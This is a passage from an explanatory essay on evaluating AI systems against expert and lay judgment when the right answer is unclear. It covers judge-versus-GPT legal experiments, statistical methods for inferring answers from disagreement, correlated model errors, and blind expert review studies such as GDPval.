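A second experiment had a more definite answer key. Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges documents for a lawsuit over a car accident, and Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same documents to GPT-5. A court had already valued the injured passenger's pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The task was to decide which state's law applied.

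In some versions the court was in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. In the others it was in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both the passenger and the driver lived. Either the accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. Either the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic, which made eight versions in all.

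By this key, GPT-5 was correct in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. The judges were correct 52% of the time, and sympathy had no significant effect on either.

| Court | Accident | Law the key required | Judges who applied it, passenger more sympathetic | Judges who applied it, driver more sympathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 33% | 100% |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 100% | 75% |
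| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 18% | 33% |

The overall score of 52% is low mostly because of the South Dakota versions, which involved a standard that calls for judgment. The published percentages imply that about 48 of the 61 judges received one of these versions, and that only about 22 of them gave the expected answer. The other 13 or so received a Wyoming version, which had a plain rule, and about 10 of them followed it, though 13 is a very small group. Posner and Saran say they are not certain that South Dakota law required the expected answer.

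The expected answer had legal support. One judge who gave it cited a comment in the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, that favours the law of the parties' shared home state if they started their trip there and intended to return. But a standard like South Dakota's gives judges some discretion, so at least some of the apparent errors may have been defensible.

GPT-5's consistency doesn't show whether the standard had only one answer. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and damages would fully compensate the other side. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time, so both were very consistent but gave opposite advice.

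The choice of target also affects which AI looks better. Suppose a second AI gave the answer most judges gave in each version of the accident case. It would match the key in only five of the eight versions but agree with roughly three-quarters of the individual judges, compared with 52% for GPT-5. A lawyer who wanted to predict a ruling should prefer the second AI.

### Were the judges wrong?

Some of the judges made mistakes. In the war crimes case, three of the 31 voted to reverse the conviction although their own written reasons supported upholding it. These look like slips, perhaps caused by the time limit. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that judges in the accident case also occasionally made factual or legal errors (summarised in University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). To find out how much of the gap comes from mistakes, researchers could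 give judges more time, point them to the passage that decides the issue, and count how many change their votes.

Other judges may have departed from the rule on purpose. *Legal realists* hold that morality and policy influence judges alongside legal rules, and some regard this as a strength because it lets courts avoid unjust results. The judges had a reason to avoid the damages cap, which would have left a badly injured woman with a third of her award. The answer key required the capped law in 46% of the judges' cases, but only 31% of the judges applied it. The shortfall was larger under South Dakota's flexible standard (17 percentage points) than under Wyoming's rule (8 points), as one would expect if judges were using their discretion. Posner and Saran add that fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind.

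The judges may instead have found it natural to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, which would explain the votes about as well. If each of the eight versions counts equally, they chose that law 66% of the time and the uncapped law 65% of the time. A new experiment could separate the two explanations by removing the cap from Kansas law, so that a dislike of caps would have no effect but a preference for the place of the accident still would. The case that judges deliberately departed from the rule would also be stronger if they kept to their votes after rereading it and defended them openly. None of the judges in the war crimes case openly relied on the defendant's character, which makes that influence harder to defend as a considered policy.

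Posner suggests that the models follow the rules because they have learned the "official story" of law. Their training data contain many judicial opinions, in which judges present each decision as following from the rules, but little about what actually moved the judges. This explanation could be true whether or not the judges were right to depart from the rules, so it doesn't show whether models should follow them.

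The evidence for it is mixed. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction and only added policy arguments for doing so. When they asked it to forecast the votes of 25 judges, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version of the case. A model that had learned the official story should have predicted that the precedent would change the votes. Sympathy affected GPT-4o's answers only when they asked it to assess the trial ruling as a legal scholar. They regard this as closer to the judges' behaviour, but by their description GPT-4o became more willing to convict the remorseful defendant, whereas the judges had been less willing. A more direct test would be to train one model on judges' opinions and another only on the facts and votes, then check whether the first followed rules more strictly.

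Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o can't be the better judge because it decided like law students, who aren't qualified to be judges. This doesn't follow, because students might be better than judges at applying one precedent to one question in an hour but worse at the rest of the job.

### Why reversals make a poor answer key

Counting a trial ruling as wrong whenever an appeal court reversed it is not a reliable way to avoid this argument, as the real case behind the war crimes experiment shows. The tribunal's trial judges convicted the officer, Momčilo Perišić, in 2011. Its appeal judges reversed the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved that his support was specifically directed towards the crimes. In 2014, in another case, the tribunal's appeal judges held that the law had no such requirement. An evaluator compiling a dataset in 2013 would therefore have marked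 the trial judges' view of the law as an error, but could have marked it as correct a year later.

Appeals are also an unrepresentative sample of disputes, because parties settle most of them and losers appeal only some of the rest. A ruling that survives appeal can still contain a mistake, since appeal courts often defer to trial judges or, as in Snell's case, uphold a result for other reasons.

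Reversal rates can also make a useless system look accurate. If appeal courts upheld 90 of 100 rulings, for example, an AI that always predicted "upheld" would be 90% accurate without reading any of them. GPT-4o may have done something similar when it gave nearly identical forecasts for the four versions of the war crimes case. Posner and Saran suspect that it had learned that appeal courts usually uphold the decision below. Reversals are a suitable reference standard for an AI that forecasts appeals, as long as the evaluator compares its accuracy with that of always predicting "upheld".

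### Testing AI against ordinary readers

The views of ordinary speakers are easier to establish, because researchers can ask them. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 AI models 138 short scenarios based on real insurance contracts. In an earlier study, 1,338 native English speakers in the United States had judged whether the insurance covered the loss in the same scenarios, with about 30 answers per scenario.

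Each model received every question in nine forms. Some changed "yes or no" to "no or yes" or reversed the order of two options. Others asked whether the model agreed that the insurance did not cover the claim. The facts and the contract stayed the same, so a reliable model should have given the same judgment each time.

A model gave the same judgment on all nine forms of the question in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. This is a harsh test, partly because one form asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that someone was *not* covered, which confuses people too. GPT-4 gave the same judgment on at least eight of the nine forms in 68 of the 138 scenarios. With the plain yes-or-no question, three models gave the same judgment on all 138 scenarios, whatever the facts.

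The models' agreement with people was moderate at best. For each scenario, Purushothama and colleagues compared the strength of a model's preference for "covered" with the share of people who gave that answer. GPT-4 did best, and its preferences on the plain question accounted for 60% of the variation in the human answers. It matched the human majority in 83% of scenarios, but only after the researchers used the human answers to choose the most favourable cut-off between "covered" and "not covered". Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61% of scenarios.

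GPT-4 was badly wrong about a scenario in which a sculptor filled her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracked and the paint damaged her walls. Her insurance policy covered damage from water that suddenly escaped from an "internal source", and gave a burst pipe and a faulty appliance as examples. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people said the damage was covered.

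Purushothama and colleagues consider one wrong answer in six too many for a court. Whether that error rate is too high depends on the alternative, since a judge relying on intuition and a dictionary can also misjudge what most people think. In a study they discuss, Eric Martínez tested GPT-4 using past American cases about ordinary meaning. It matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of the items, and Martínez concluded that AI models can track public opinion at least as well as the courts did. Noise in the human answers also makes a perfect score unrealistic, since 30 people drawn from an evenly divided public will often split 60% to 40%.

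The 15 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and most were small or old. This was partly deliberate. Newsom and others had argued that models understand ordinary meaning because they learn from so much ordinary text, so the researchers chose mainly models with little training beyond that text. The results are good evidence against that argument but weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

The closest thing to an update is a 2026 study by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, which collected new human answers and tested GPT-5, a model that has since been superseded. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 was fairly stable across different wordings when it reasoned before answering, but it still did not correlate well with human judgment. Its answers had become more reliable but were still not a valid measure of ordinary meaning. This may be because a model that analyses a clause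 step by step reads it more like a lawyer than like a policyholder. If so, training that improves a model's performance on doctrine could make it worse at predicting ordinary readers' interpretations.

### Should judges consult a model?

The best-known argument for doing so is *Generative Interpretation*, a 2024 article by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman. One of their methods converts phrases into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how close the lists are. For an insurance contract that mentioned a "flood", for example, "heavy rainfall" was closer to "flood" than "burst pipe" was. They argue that a model need not be perfect as long as it is harder to misuse than the existing tools.

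Judges can search dictionaries for a convenient definition, and they seldom explain why they chose one over another. Surveys can measure public understanding directly, but judges rarely have the time or money to run one. Newsom points out that querying a chatbot is free, that ordinary people can do it too, and that a judge can publish the questions and answers. He proposes using models alongside dictionaries and would not let them decide cases.

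Critics reply that models make it easy for judges to keep querying until they get the answer they want. Jonathan Choi took five contract questions from Arbel and Hoffman's article, generated 2,000 paraphrases of each, and found that the answers were sensitive to wording. Publishing the queries helps only if the judge publishes all of them, including any that produced an unwelcome answer. GPT-5's answers are more stable, which weakens this objection but doesn't address a second one, that a stable answer may still differ from what people think. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein raise both objections in *Generative Misinterpretation*.

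It is also unclear what a model's answer is evidence of. When someone asks what "landscaping" means, the model may be summarising dictionaries and online discussions about the word rather than the way people use it. A judge who had already consulted a dictionary would then be counting much the same evidence twice. Models can also omit usages. Newsom found that ChatGPT mentioned only the sled sense of "toboggan", although in parts of the United States the word means a knitted hat.

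Newsom now thinks that asking ChatGPT whether the trampoline was landscaping may have been a mistake. He would ask only for the general meaning of a word, try several prompts and several models, and report the range of answers. This is sensible, but it measures how much the models' answers vary, which may differ greatly from how much people's answers do. A developer who wants courts to rely on a model should first show that it can predict survey results on words it has not been tuned for, including how evenly people are divided.

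The division matters because the appeal court was prepared to read an ambiguous word in the policyholder's favour. If 55% of people would call Snell's work landscaping and 45% would not, the word is arguably ambiguous. In that case, Bard's answer that it depends on the definition would have been more useful to the court than ChatGPT's "yes".

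## Can the right answers be inferred from the pattern of disagreement alone?

When neither an authority nor a later event settles a question, an evaluator still knows which experts agreed with each other. If one expert usually agrees with colleagues and another rarely does, the first is probably more accurate and deserves more weight. Statisticians use this idea to estimate the right answers and each expert's accuracy together, without an answer key. Their methods work well if experts make mistakes independently, but experts and AI models often don't.

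### Estimating answers and error rates together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the best-known method for patient records, where the true answer may be unavailable. Their model includes a table for each rater, showing how likely the rater is to give each answer for each possible correct answer. These tables can distinguish raters by the kinds of errors they make as well as by overall accuracy. For example, one rater might miss 30% of genuine anaemia cases but almost never record anaemia wrongly, while another might rarely miss a case but often record anaemia in patients who don't have it.

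The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the majority answer on each case as a provisional answer key.
2. Estimate how common each answer is, and each rater's error rates against the key.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer on every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The inferred answer can differ from the majority's. Suppose yes and no are equally common. One examiner, who is right 95% of the time, answers yes, and two who are right 65% of the time answer no. The probability of this pattern is 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.116 if yes is correct, and 0.05 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.021 if no is correct. Yes is therefore more than five times as likely as no to be correct.

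Multiplying the probabilities in this way is valid only if the raters' errors are independent given the correct answer. The model also assumes, as Kucharski notes, that each case has a single correct answer, so it cannot represent open cases. It sorts cases into separate categories, which makes it poorly suited to essay quality or house values, since these vary continuously. *AGORA* (2026) formalizes this last problem.

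### When the answer is what a group holds

*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a similar model for anthropologists. Suppose an anthropologist wants to learn which diseases the people in a town believe are contagious, whether or not a doctor would agree. The anthropologist asks them, but doesn't know in advance who is well informed about local beliefs.

In the model, each person knows the shared answer with a certain probability, called *cultural competence*, and otherwise guesses. Someone with a competence of 0.80 would give the shared answer to 90% of yes-or-no questions, because half of their guesses would match it. The model assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person's competence is the same on every question.

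Romney and colleagues tested whether agreement alone could reveal the right answers. They gave 41 students 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions and estimated each student's competence only from how much the students agreed with each other. These estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the students' real scores. The method also recovered the correct answer to every question except one, which said that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. Most students thought this was true, but the star was Kirk Douglas.

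The inferred answer matched what most students believed, even though they were wrong about the film. The cultural consensus model therefore fits professional convention better than a model of hidden facts does. If the correct code for "probable pneumonia" depends on what coders have agreed to do, then the goal is to infer what they agreed.

The model can also be used to check whether a shared answer key exists. If it does, a single factor, competence, should account for most of the pattern of agreement. Romney and colleagues used data from 24 people in urban Guatemala who had sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious. One factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the next for only 8%, so these people shared beliefs about contagion. But when 23 people sorted the diseases by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" remedies, the two largest factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and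 11 people had negative scores on the first. Romney and colleagues concluded that there was no common belief about remedies. An evaluator who found the same pattern among examiners should not build a single answer key from their marks.

However, a profession's convention includes its written rules as well as its members' beliefs. The model measures only how closely people match the group, so it would rate every coder in a hospital as highly competent even if they all ignored the same guideline. It would also give a low competence score to an examiner who consistently followed a defensible minority policy.

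### Three raters and no answer key

The arithmetic is simplest for yes-or-no cases on which each rater is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If A is right 90% of the time and B is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. For any such pair:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × first rater's accuracy − 1) × (2 × second rater's accuracy − 1)

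Each bracket on the right is that rater's competence in the model by Romney and colleagues. It is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for someone tossing a coin.

Suppose an evaluator knows only how often three raters agree. A and B agree on 82% of cases, A and C on 74%, and B and C on 74%. The left-hand side of the formula is 0.64 for the first pair and 0.48 for the other two. A's and B's competences must be equal, because each gives 0.48 when multiplied by C's. Their product is 0.64, so each is 0.80. C's competence is then 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60. These competences correspond to A and B being right 90% of the time and C being right 80% of the time.

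Two raters would not be enough, since their agreement rate provides one equation with two unknowns. Even three raters leave a second solution, in which A and B are right 10% of the time and C is right 20% of the time, because raters who are nearly always wrong also agree often. To rule it out, the evaluator has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

### When two raters share their training

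Suppose A and B picked up the same mistaken habits from the same training. Each is still right 90% of the time. C is still right 80% of the time, and its errors are still independent of theirs. But A and B now agree on 95% of cases, and they are both wrong on 7.5%, compared with 1% when their errors were independent.

Their agreement with C is still 74%, so the formula gives A and B a competence of √0.90, or 0.949.

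| | Actual accuracy | Estimate when errors are independent | Estimate when A and B share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 90% | 90% | 97% |
| Rater B | 90% | 90% | 97% |
| Rater C | 80% | 80% | 75% |

A and B appear to have improved and C to have got worse, although nobody's accuracy has changed. The effect on individual cases is more serious. In the original example, when A and B agreed against C, they were right 95% of the time. With shared errors, they are right only 74% of the time, but an evaluator who trusted the new estimates would be 99.8% sure they were right.

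Three raters give three equations with three unknowns, so the numbers fit perfectly even if A and B were too close. A fourth rater would give six equations with four unknowns, and a mismatch might then reveal the problem. But extra raters cannot expose an error that all of them share.

### Agreement among AI models

A could be an examiner and B an AI trained on that examiner's marks. If the examiner gives too much credit for length and the AI has learned to do the same, their agreement is no evidence that a long essay deserved its score.

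Models also share errors with one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors, 0.39, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

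For nine models this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The Dawid-Skene method did not help much. It scored 70.7% on this test, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote, and 89.5% on a related test, compared with 88.7% for the majority vote.

"Wrong" here means that the models disagreed with most of the 100 annotators. About half of the mistakes shared by all nine models came from answering "contradiction" too readily. The models may have been applying a stricter idea of contradiction than the annotators rather than sharing a blind spot, and the correlation between their mistakes is the same either way.

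Using more capable models does not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers hundreds of models and reports that the more accurate ones tend to have more similar errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with newer models. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two AI responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By Kohli's formula, the three counted as about 1.4 independent votes.

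Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence, equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, from a panel of eleven that included five much weaker models. But the panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the original three, so independence is of limited use if the judges are often wrong.

Legal questions show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. If the questions had four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right about as often, so the 98.4% is weak evidence that the group has untapped knowledge.

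Agreement among several models therefore adds only weak evidence that an expert is mistaken. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to estimate how accurate the models are and which errors they share. Where convention is the answer key, those answers have to come from experts, so they can reveal mistakes that the models share with one another but not bias that the models have learned from the experts.

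### The surprisingly popular answer

All these methods start from the answers people gave. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, also ask each person to predict how others will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large and historic city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and expect many others to get it wrong. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would say yes if it were. People who are unsure whether it is the capital will predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. In fact 60% say yes, which is fewer than predicted, so "no" is surprisingly popular and is the right answer.

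Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. In one of the studies, 25 dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were benign or malignant, and biopsies supplied the answers. In another, art professionals, mostly gallery managers, judged whether 90 works were worth more than $30,000. Expensive works are rare, and each professional allowed for that, so majority voting compounded their shared caution. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of calling it expensive, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect reduced the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%, which removed the bias.

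Unusually, this method can correct an error that most experts share, without using the true prices. But it depends on some experts having the right information and on people having a reasonable idea of what others think. If no appraiser has noticed that a district is overpriced, there is no informed minority for the method to find. Prelec and colleagues also acknowledge that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong.

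Later tests on predictions found smaller benefits. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, defined experts by a knowledge test and compared the method with a majority vote. Among these experts, the method correctly predicted 60.2% of American football games, against 59.0% for the majority, and 82.7% of election races, against 79.6%, a difference of only two or three games and three or four races. Among people who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the method did worse than the majority, at 71.8% against 77.3%.

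Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method for legal disputes and judgments of artistic merit. Its use is harder to justify when there is no fact for the minority to know. Suppose 30% of examiners take a mark off for an incorrect statement, and examiners on average predict that only 20% do. Taking the mark off is then surprisingly popular, but this shows only that the stricter policy is more common than examiners think.

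The method also doesn't transfer easily to AI. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied a version that infers the predictions from how models' answers correlate across many questions. They proved that, in their setting, this version gives the correct answer no larger an expected lead than majority voting does. They attribute this to models having less of the systematic bias that the method corrects in people. That is hard to reconcile with models choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A simpler explanation is that this version doesn't collect any model's own predictions of what the others will get wrong.

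### What logic alone can prove

An evaluator can also make no assumptions about independence and work out only which accuracies are possible. If two experts disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 20. On the other 80, both could be right or both could be wrong. Their average accuracy could therefore be anything from 10% to 90%, so they can't both be more than 90% accurate. If they had agreed on all 100 cases, their accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

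*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to more than two answers. In one example, a panel of researchers and GPT-4 compared the same 25 pairs of chatbot responses. The panel preferred the first response 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4 preferred the first 4 times and the second 18 times, and called 3 ties.

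The two graders cannot both have been right on more than two-thirds of the cases in every category. If they had been, the answer key could contain at most 5 firsts, because GPT-4 chose "first" only 4 times. It could contain at most 14 seconds, because the panel chose "second" only 10 times, and at most 4 ties, because GPT-4 chose "tie" only 3 times. That makes 23 cases, but there were 25. Corrada-Emmanuel gives a much lower limit of 46%, which appears to be a mistake. Both graders could reach two-thirds in every category if the key had 6 firsts, 15 seconds and 4 ties.

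The proof doesn't identify which grader fell short, and it assumes that a correct answer exists. If two responses are equally good in different ways, the graders may disagree without either being wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes that researchers who build an answer key from disagreeing experts should also report what the disagreement implies about the experts' accuracy. This would be more informative than stating that the experts agreed 80% of the time, as long as readers remember that it is only an upper limit on accuracy.

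Contradictions can prove that two models share an error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked models separately about each claim in a pair of opposites, such as that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If two models accept both claims, both models must be wrong about one of them, and the evaluator doesn't need to know which. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved an error rate of at least 11%.

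An evaluator could check models for contradictions in an insurance dispute by asking each one separately whether the policy covers the loss and whether the policy excludes it. But two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one don't contradict themselves, so this test can't distinguish them from models that are both right. Finding that kind of error takes new information about the case, such as a blind comparison of the competing answers.

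## Can blind review show who is right when AI and experts disagree?

In blind review, an expert who had no part in the original work compares the first expert's answer with the AI's without knowing who produced which. The reviewer can side with either, whereas accuracy scores count the first expert's answer as correct.

### Setting up the comparison

Suppose an AI and a medical coder have worked through the same 500 clinic notes and produced different lists of codes for 200 of them. The evaluator then takes five steps:

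1. Collect the notes on which the lists differ.
2. Remove every sign of who made each list, including its formatting.
3. Show the two lists in random order, in case the reviewer tends to favour the first.
4. Ask an uninvolved coder to choose the first list, the second, both or neither.
5. Mix in pairs of lists from two human coders and treat them in the same way.

An answer of "both" suggests that the case is open or that the sources follow different policies, while "neither" suggests that both sources made mistakes. The human pairs provide a baseline. If the reviewer accepts both lists in 40% of the human pairs but only 15% of the human-AI pairs, the AI's disagreements with the coder are more serious than a colleague's would be.

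### From choices to a ranking

When there are several coders and several models, simple win rates can mislead because some sources face stronger opponents. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for this by giving each source a strength:

probability that A beats B = A's strength / (A's strength + B's strength)

If sources A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A beats B 67% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. In practice, the strengths are unknown, so a computer finds the ones that make the reviewer's choices most probable. It can then rank A above C even if the reviewer never compared them directly. Researchers usually report the logarithms of the strengths as scores. Two sources with equal scores would each win half the time, and a source that scores 0.69 higher than another would win 67% of the time.

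The model assumes that quality lies on a single scale. If A is better at coding heart disease and B at coding injuries, the ranking depends on how many notes of each kind the evaluator included. The ranking also reflects only the reviewer's preferences, so if the reviewer likes long lists, the source with the longest lists will rank first.

### Seventy-two codes and one verifier

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (*Agreement Is Not Quality*, 2026) used this design on 2,560 messages from teachers and other educators to an AI assistant. The task was to label each message with any of 72 codes for what the educator wanted, such as grading or lesson planning. Three human coders practised together for three rounds, then worked independently. Five AI models received the same codebook, including definitions the human coders had written.

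The models did badly on the usual measure, agreement with human coders. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.52 between two human coders but only 0.30 between a model and a human. Liu and colleagues then showed 855 pairs of code lists to one verifier, who had a doctorate in education, had taught in schools, and had not coded any of the messages. Of these pairs, 555 compared a human with a model, 210 compared two models, and 85 compared two humans. The other five covered rare codes.

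The verifier preferred one list to the other in 94% of comparisons. Among the 515 human-model pairs where it had a clear preference, it chose the human's list 51.5% of the time, a lead small enough to be chance.

| | Share of clear choices won against human coders |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% |

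The even split depends on which models took part. Without GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the remaining models would have won 55% of the time. A verifier who chose at random would also have produced an even split, but probably not such large differences between models.

On the Bradley-Terry scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.351, the best human coder 0.288 and GPT-4o −0.524. With these scores, Claude Opus 4.8 would win 52% of comparisons against the best human coder and 71% against GPT-4o. GPT-4o ranked last even though Claude Haiku 4.5 lost to humans slightly more often, because the ranking also includes comparisons between models.

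For each code that appeared on only one of the two lists, Liu and colleagues calculated how often the verifier endorsed its use. They describe four patterns:

| Pattern | Example | Endorsed when a human used it | Endorsed when a model used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and models agree, and the verifier accepts both equally | Special education | 64% | 64% |
| Humans agree with one another, but the verifier prefers the models' use | English language arts skills | 30% | 61% |
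| Humans and models rarely agree, and the verifier prefers the models' use | Inquiry and deep questions | 23% | 65% |
| Humans and models rarely agree, and the verifier prefers the humans' use | Tiered scaffolding | 86% | 27% |

The code "tiered scaffolding" means adapting support to students at different levels. Educators often imply this rather than ask for it, and the models applied the code too freely. Liu and colleagues recommend leaving 15 codes of this kind to humans. They would trust the models over the humans on 12 others, including inquiry and deep questions.

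They interpret the result for English skills as shared bias, in which the human coders had agreed on too narrow a reading of the code. The evidence for this is weak. Each human list came from one coder, who may have disagreed with the other two about that message. A direct test would use only messages on which all three coders gave the same answer. Also, if the coders had used the code too sparingly, the verifier should have accepted most of their uses of it, but it endorsed only 30% of the contested ones. The verifier judged whole lists, so a code could lose because of the other codes on its list. The samples are also small, with a median of 18 contested pairs per code.

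The study's main weakness is that it had only one verifier. A verifier who applies the codes broadly will side with models that also apply them broadly, so a difference in how two experts apply the codes will look like a mistake by the human coders. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a different expert might have endorsed the coders' interpretation.

A single verifier's inconsistency can also make good and bad sources look alike. Suppose a model's list is better in 70% of the pairs, and the verifier recognises the better list 75% of the time. The model will win only 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 60% of the comparisons. Several verifiers, each judging some pairs twice in opposite orders, would let researchers measure both problems. The study gives good reason to doubt that low agreement with human coders means poor coding, but without these checks it can't establish which codes the humans got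 wrong.

### Blind comparisons of professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to work from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and estate agents. The researchers all work at OpenAI, which made several of the models they tested. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks and supplied a finished piece of work for each. The tasks would take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other members of the same occupation compared the professional's work with a model's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour.

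Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement between graders by scoring a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then subtracting the gap between two graders' scores from 1. Agreement averaged 70.8%. Graders who tossed coins would average 50%, so this is equivalent to a kappa of at most 0.42. A single grader's preference is therefore weak evidence about a single piece of work, although averages over many comparisons are more reliable.

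Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested in *GDPval*, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. A later conference poster with the same title reports about 74% for the top model. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its more recent GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

Counting wins and ties together favors the models. If two equally good professionals tied 10% of the time, each would win or tie 55% of the comparisons. The published win rates compare models only with the professional who supplied the original work, so they don't show how often one professional would win or tie against another.

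The graders could sometimes have guessed which version came from a model. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the writing style, and Grok's responses occasionally identified it by name. Presentation may also have influenced the graders. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of the time on plain text but 48% on PowerPoint slides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations, so formatting may not explain the whole gap.

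They also asked more experts to review work on which GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these ratings, the expert judged GPT-5's version better. In about 3%, the expert called GPT-5's version catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The experts could see on the rating form that the first grader had preferred the human's version. Reviewers tend to stay close to an earlier judgment, so 23% may be too low.

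Evidence from outside the test is limited. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) links larger gains on GDPval to faster growth in businesses' use of OpenAI's most advanced models. But the correlation was only 0.34 across 19 types of department, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few types of department, a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance, and people may use a model more for reasons other than the quality of its work.

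An evaluator can reduce the influence of polish by asking raters separate questions instead of one about overall preference. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged in turn whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper.

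That comparison favours the AI reviewers because they could make at most five criticisms per paper. The human reviewers averaged 8.8, which probably included more minor points. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, but about a quarter of their criticisms raised issues no human reviewer had mentioned. A score based on agreement would have counted these as mismatches, whether or not they were correct.

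### When models disagree with one another

Blind review takes too much expert time to use on every case, so evaluators need a way to choose which cases to send. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested whether disagreement among models can help make that choice. They took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text contains negative campaigning. The three researchers, all doctoral students, each labelled 100 texts per study without discussing them. Thirteen models labelled the same texts.

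Nakamura and colleagues then compared the models with one human coder at a time. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the models matched that coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed with each other, but on only 66% when they disagreed. In the other seven studies, the figure fell from 81% to 65%. The models also disagreed more with one another on texts where the humans disagreed. In the studies with higher human agreement, two randomly chosen models gave different labels 7.5% of the time when all three humans agreed and 25% of the time when they did not.

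In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answering questions about court opinions expressed less certainty when three human annotators disagreed on the answer.

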